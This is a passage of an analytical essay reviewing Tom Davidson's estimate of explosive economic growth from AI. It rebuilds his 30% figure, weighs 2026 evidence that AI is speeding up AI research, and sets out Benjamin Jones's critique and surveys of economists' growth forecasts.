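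Kwa (2026), also at METR, tried to infer the speed-up from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Coding is only part of research, so the total gain must be less than eightfold. Using standard economic models, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

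In *TasteVal*, an outside benchmark, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill that code counts don't measure. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A model that matches the expert's score with half as much computing for its experiments is rated 2. The leading models' ratings have doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% range 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

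Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem each time, so the benchmark doesn't test how well they choose which problem to study. Its results matter because scarce computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run. AI that chooses better experiments eases that limit by getting more from the same computers, while faster coding would not.

### Why faster research can leave GDP growth unchanged

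Bottlenecks weaken the effect of automation at every step from an individual researcher's work to GDP. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on its assessment, examines the first steps. Cotra treats an AI model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software efficiency must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

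Software research in turn needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

speed of software progress = √(research labour × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, research labour must become four to nine times as effective. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

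So on these assumptions, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of AI progress. Cotra's tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the 26% of work that Claude leads. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people moved to the remaining tasks, the formula in the previous section would give only a 1.8-fold gain, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. For the tenfold figure to be right, AI must also greatly speed up the work that people still lead, or tasks must be much easier to substitute for each other.

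The link from AI progress to GDP is weaker still. National accounts value a company's in-house research at roughly what it costs, so a laboratory that makes two years' progress in one year on the same budget adds nothing extra to GDP that year. The benefit comes when other firms use the better models, but most firms use AI little or not at all.

Even rapid adoption would have a small effect at first, because a product contributes to growth in proportion to its share of spending. If AI services make up 1% of GDP and their quantity doubles every year, they add one percentage point to growth. If their price also halves every year, their share stays at 1% and their contribution stays at one percentage point. To lift total growth to 30% while everything else grows at 2%, AI services growing at this speed would need to make up about 29% of all spending.

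Nordhaus's spending test examines whether that share would rise. He found that information technology took a growing share of consumption in every period he examined, even as its prices fell. But across the six sectors, lower prices did not consistently raise total spending, so growing incomes or new products may have caused the share to grow.

### Which indicator should move first

Labour becomes accumulable again only if AI earns money by doing work, that money buys more computing power, and the extra computing power runs more AI workers. Automation of AI research can begin before any of this happens. It is evidence that AI can do some skilled work, but not that the income from that work pays for more AI workers.

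Investment also rises early, because companies build before the income they expect arrives. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they increasingly depend on outside finance. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter found that this spending could be justified by a possible boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. That is evidence of what investors expect, and they could be wrong.

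Among economy-wide measures of actual results, capital's share of income should change noticeably before GDP growth does. In the Cobb-Douglas example of the previous section, automation that raises the share from 40% to 60% adds only 0.6 percentage points to growth. This would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, while a 20-point rise in capital's share would be obvious. Since 1950 the American share has stayed between 33% and 42%, far below the 75% at which growth begins to accelerate in that example.

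A flat capital share of income is only weak evidence that machines are not replacing people. By Jones and Tonetti's rough measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while capital's share barely changed. As machines get cheaper, firms spend less on each automated task, which can offset the effect of automating more tasks. A rising share can also mislead, as it probably did after 2000.

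The more convincing sign would be a rise in capital's share that began in the industries using AI most, while their output grew and their workers' total hours fell. Economists could look for it by repeating Syverson's comparison of sectors, using capital's share instead of productivity. If AI companies were also paying for new data centres mainly with earnings from their existing AI, the old feedback loop would be operating again, perhaps years before it showed in GDP.

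## How the adjustments became a probability

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10% in his report's conclusion and at about 30% in an appendix. He thinks there is more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and more than a one-third chance that explosive growth then follows. Multiplying these two lower limits gives the 10%. The appendix figure is his central estimate, which uses higher values for both inputs. It also uses a slightly stricter definition of explosive growth, under which income per person must grow by more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100.

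### Rebuilding the 30%

The calculation starts with a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any task a top-quality person could do remotely. Davidson expects that such AI would soon produce the robots that explosive growth also needs. He allows 20 years for growth to speed up, so the virtual worker has to arrive by 2080. He estimates the chance of that as a weighted average of three forecasts:

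0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%

The 50% is his own reading of Cotra's model of when the computing power for such AI will become affordable. Cotra was then his colleague at Open Philanthropy. The 45% comes from surveys of AI researchers, and the 15% from his earlier study of how long comparable technologies took to develop. He rounds the result to 45%.

He then gives an 80% chance that AI able to replace workers would have a strong tendency to cause explosive growth, and a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would stop it. The chance of explosive growth once the AI exists is therefore 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. If the AI doesn't arrive, he still leaves a 2% chance of explosive growth from some other cause. The total is

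0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.28

which he rounds to 30%. Compared with the floor, the chance of AI arriving is 1.5 times higher and the chance of growth following is 1.8 times higher, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual worker by 2080, from Cotra's model | 50% | Modelled, then lowered by judgement from Cotra's 70% |
| Virtual worker by 2080, from surveys | 45% | Measured, but only as opinion |
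| Virtual worker by 2080, from past technologies | 15% | Modelled, using judged comparisons |
| Weights on these forecasts | 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | Judged |
| AI tends to cause explosive growth | 80% | Modelled, with judged weights on the models |
| A bottleneck prevents it | 25% | Judged |
| Explosive growth without such AI | 2% | Judged |

None of the figures in the table is a measurement of the economy. The bottleneck figure has the least support, since Davidson says he did very little research on it. In his main text he says only that the chance is below 50%.

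The long history of GWP enters the calculation mainly through the 80%. Davidson began with the weight he gives to theories in which growth comes from new ideas. He favours these theories partly because they explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900. He raised this weight to 90% because some other theories also predict an explosion, then lowered it to 80% in case no existing model applies once machines can replace all human labour. The calculation does not use the median of 2043 that Roodman's curve gives for the first year of explosive growth, or the 2093 that Davidson got from his own variant of Roodman's model. This variant, the growth-multiplier model, starts from the growth rate actually observed and projects changes in it from the ratios between past growth rates, with more weight on recent ones.

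The demographic transition has a clearer effect. It is the main reason Davidson gives an explosion without AI only a 2% chance and thinks a slowdown is more likely than an explosion. He gives about a 40% chance to growth in income per person falling below 1.5% a year, 25% to it staying roughly the same, and 8% to a lasting rise to between 5% and 30%.

### Changing one input at a time

Davidson says that on a different day his answer might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. His formula shows which inputs could move it that far:

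| Change | Chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Virtual worker by 2080: 15%, from past technologies alone | 11% |
| Virtual worker by 2080: 70%, Cotra's best guess | 43% |
| Virtual worker by 2080: certain | 60% |
| AI tends to cause explosive growth: 50% | 18% |
| A bottleneck prevents it: 50% | 19% |
| Explosive growth given AI: 75% | 35% |
| Explosive growth without AI: 10% | 33% |

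Davidson says he would have chosen 75% if he had not split the question into parts. Even if he were certain that explosive growth would follow the AI's arrival, the total probability would reach only 46% unless he also raised his probability that the AI arrives.

Most of the new evidence also concerns the arrival date. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published three updates in 2026. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

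Less than three months later, the forecasts moved much further. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given an even chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Davidson gave similar odds (45%) to a similar system, his virtual worker, but by 2080, more than fifty years later.

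Their largest piece of evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI is making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. A forecast that changes this much because of one report on one company could change again. But the 45% in Davidson's formula is his probability that the AI arrives by 2080, so the new forecasts could be decades too early and still justify raising it. Raising it to 90% would make the total 54%.

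The new forecasts provide almost no evidence about what happens to the economy after the AI arrives. The total can't exceed 60% unless the 80% or the 25% also changes. But an early arrival leaves more time for obstacles to clear. A bottleneck lasting forty years would prevent an explosion this century if the AI arrived in 2080, but not if it arrived in 2028.

### The motive for the report

Davidson says Open Philanthropy wanted the report as a check on forecasts of transformative AI, which it used to choose between causes. Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that makes GWP grow by about 20–30% a year, and had put its probability at roughly 80% by 2100 and 50% by 2050. Davidson thought these probabilities high for an "extraordinary claim", and asked whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss them. He concluded that it did not.

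This question puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, because Cotra's forecast stands if economics is merely inconclusive. Davidson says explicitly that anyone who wants to rule out explosive growth must reject every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do when we know so little. That is a fair reply to someone who puts the chance at zero, but it can't justify 30%, because our ignorance also makes it hard to reject the theories that predict stagnation.

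Davidson was checking whether Cotra's forecast was too high, but her model has 70% of the weight in his estimate of when the AI arrives, so his total is not an independent check. If he had left the model out and weighted the other two sources equally, the chance of arrival would have been 30% and the total 19%. His 60% chance that growth follows does test the forecast, because it comes from growth theory.

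There is good evidence that the motive did not determine the result. Davidson gave about 30% to an outcome close to the one Cotra had given 80%. He lowered Cotra's figure for 2080 from 70% to 50%, kept his probability of explosive growth given AI at 60% although his instinct was 75%, and built a model that delayed the explosion by half a century. Open Philanthropy also sent drafts to outside economists and published the reviews of those who agreed. One reader, Philip Trammell, found an error in a proof, and the report links to his correction.

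However, some of these cautious choices are no better supported than optimistic ones would have been. Davidson says he was "somewhat conservative" at several points, which means he used lower numbers than he believed. This makes the report harder to accuse of exaggeration, but it also makes the 30% harder to interpret, since it combines his estimate with a concession to sceptical readers.

### Benjamin Jones's review

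Benjamin Jones, an economist who had written the paper on essential tasks with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, praised the report's balance in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* but thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely. He declined to give a probability, but if he meant a 10% chance of explosive growth given the AI, Davidson's formula would give a total of about 6%.

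Jones accepted that growth had accelerated, relying on an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that doesn't depend on ancient output figures. People die below a certain level of consumption, and American income per person is now about 100 times that level. At 2% a year, income rises a hundredfold in about 230 years, so growth at that rate can't have begun much before 1800, and earlier growth in income must have been far slower. This is stronger evidence of acceleration than anything in the ancient GWP series, although it doesn't show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

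Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, has a precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends on which ancient rate one picks. If the ancient rate was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% a year plausible. If it was zero, the reasoning would make any rate plausible. In every case the absolute increase is about three percentage points, and nothing in history resembles the 27-point increase needed to reach 30%.

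Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss growth of 3%. He also suggested counting only rates that lasted through several doublings of GWP, which would exclude rates close to zero.

The choice between ratios and differences also affects Davidson's growth-multiplier model. He notes that the model would predict explosive growth much later if it measured changes in growth as differences. He chose ratios to match Roodman's equation, in which each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by a fixed amount. Using ratios is therefore reasonable for someone who already accepts the feedback loop, but it gives no separate support to the forecast.

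To show how extreme 30% growth would be, Jones also noted that after 25 years it would make people about 700 times richer (he rounds this to 1,000), a larger increase than the whole rise in American income from near-starvation levels. Davidson answered that much past progress had supported more people instead of raising incomes, and that ten years at 30% would bring roughly as much progress as the previous century. Jones agreed that he may have overstated the comparison, and said that a limited period of such growth, like a decade, seemed more plausible. Davidson's appendix requires only a little over ten years of it, so they disagreed less on this point than their conclusions suggest.

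They disagreed more about how quickly an economy could rebuild itself. Jones argued that doubling productivity every two and a half years would mean replacing equipment and infrastructure almost continuously, while the owners and workers who stood to lose tried to block the change. Davidson looked for ways that growth could avoid these obstacles. If AI let everyone consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise a hundredfold from today's $10,000. Over 18 years, that would be growth of about 30% a year.

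Jones replied that this was a different theory. Most countries already fail to use technology that exists elsewhere, usually because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and growth models with AI don't explain how AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that skilled people who move to poor countries still earn high salaries, which suggests that a shortage of skill is part of the problem and that AI could relieve it. This is a reasonable argument for faster catch-up growth, but a weaker argument that the world could avoid new infrastructure, since a millionaire's consumption includes large houses and a lot of travel.

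Jones and Davidson differed on one number for bottlenecks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by only 50%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.37. Davidson assumed an elasticity of two-thirds and got a fourfold rise. At 30% annual growth, even a fourfold rise would take only five years, so Davidson's argument requires AI to keep moving into new tasks. He said it might do so by extending human life or controlling robots.

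Another reviewer, Anton Korinek, suggested that an economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year even if the human economy did not. Davidson thought this growth could last longer, because it would not depend on what people want to buy. But a forecast of GWP would then depend on whether statisticians counted goods that machines produce for other machines.

### Projections that exclude an explosion in advance

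Economists who project output to 2100 usually reach a very different answer, and Davidson examined how. Many use a growth model in which technology, capital and labour produce output:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

They take future labour L from UN population projections, let capital K build up from investment, and assume that technology A keeps growing at its average rate since 1900. In the long run, output per person then grows at technology's growth rate divided by (1 − α). If α is 0.4 and technology grows by 1.2% a year, output per person grows by 2% a year. To get 30% growth, the modeller would have to assume that technology grows by 18% a year. As in Solow's model, extra output can't speed up technology, so the model can't produce an explosion by itself.

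Other economists extrapolate growth statistically:

growth = μ + u

Here μ is a constant and u is a disturbance that averages zero over time. The two papers of this kind that Davidson studied put average growth at about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 1%. Explosive growth would lie more than 25 standard deviations above that average, which makes its probability tiny. But this result follows from the assumption that the long-run average never changes. The equation would give a constant average even if a forecaster fitted it to data in which growth was clearly accelerating.

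Using only data from after 1900 and assuming a constant average is sensible for a twenty-year forecast. The preference affects the conclusion when a forecaster treats the resulting probability as evidence against an explosion, because the equation would have given much the same answer whatever the evidence. Davidson suggests a fairer version that adds a number like Roodman's scale exponent and estimates it from the same modern data. He expects that this version would still make explosive growth unlikely, but much less unlikely than the original does.

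### Asking economists

Surveys avoid this problem, because people can allow for events that a model leaves out. Davidson relied on one by Christensen and colleagues (2018), who asked economists nominated by their peers to forecast average growth in world income per person up to 2100. The combined forecast had a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12%. No expert gave more than a 10% chance to average growth above 6%. Davidson calls this the conventional side's most compelling evidence against explosive growth.

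The question was less suited to the purpose than it looks, partly because it asked about average growth. Ten years of growth at 30% and seventy at 2% would average only about 5% a year. The combined forecast gives an average that high less than a 0.5% chance, which is low but not astronomically low. Christensen and colleagues also didn't ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. They showed respondents growth data for 1900–2000 and didn't mention AI. On average, respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

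A newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, asked about AI directly. The final sample included 69 economists. Respondents spent about eight hours on average, and forecast American GDP growth overall and under three scenarios for AI in 2030. Economists gave a 14% chance to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost.

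| Group | Growth in 2045–49, overall | Growth in 2045–49, rapid scenario | Range in rapid scenario (10th–90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Forecasters with strong records | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

These figures are medians. The overall forecast of 2.5% is about a percentage point higher than the two long-term comparison forecasts, 1.3% and 1.6%, so economists who consider AI expect somewhat faster growth. But even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects nothing close to explosive growth. The economists' reasons included the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to affect productivity, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population.

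This is better evidence than the 2018 survey, since nobody could have overlooked AI. The forecasts for 2045–49 also come 15 to 19 years after the scenario's date, close to the 20 years that Davidson allows. He gives a 60% chance of explosive growth by 2100 once AI can replace workers, while the typical economist gives at most a 10% chance of growth above 7% in 2045–49. Part of the gap may arise because people still do some tasks in the scenario, and because it describes what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. The forecasts also cover only one country and do not extend past 2050.

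Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited to take the survey completed it, and the economists who did were younger and less often cited than those invited. The published distributions group all growth above 10% together, so they don't show how much probability anyone gave to 30% growth. The results offer little support for the earlier forecasts of Open Philanthropy, which funded the survey.

Experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. This matters for Davidson's calculation because beliefs about the economic effects enter the formula through the 80% and the 25%, which the AI Futures Project's new dates don't change.

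### Later uses of the curve

Karnofsky used the historical curve in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, citing Roodman's projection that the economy is on track to reach infinite size this century. In Cold Takes, he explains that he also wanted the curve to answer the objection that transformative AI would break a pattern of constant growth, so anyone who predicts it must meet a very high burden of proof. If the growth rate has changed greatly before, a forecaster does not need exceptional evidence to predict that it will change again.

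The argument removes a reason to dismiss the forecast but does not give it a probability, so most doubts about ancient data do not undermine it. Separate jumps in growth would also remove that reason.

Karnofsky guesses that a good replacement for Roodman's extrapolation would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. He bases this guess on Hanson's growth modes, but Hanson's projected dates span about two centuries, so they are weak evidence for explosive growth by 2100 if Roodman's curve is wrong.

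More recent forecasts of AI's arrival do not use the curve. The methods that Lifland and colleagues list extrapolate how well AI chooses experiments, how much it speeds up programmers and how much of Anthropic's research it performs. These quantities have changed measurably within months, whereas the case for the historical curve still depends on population estimates for the ancient world.
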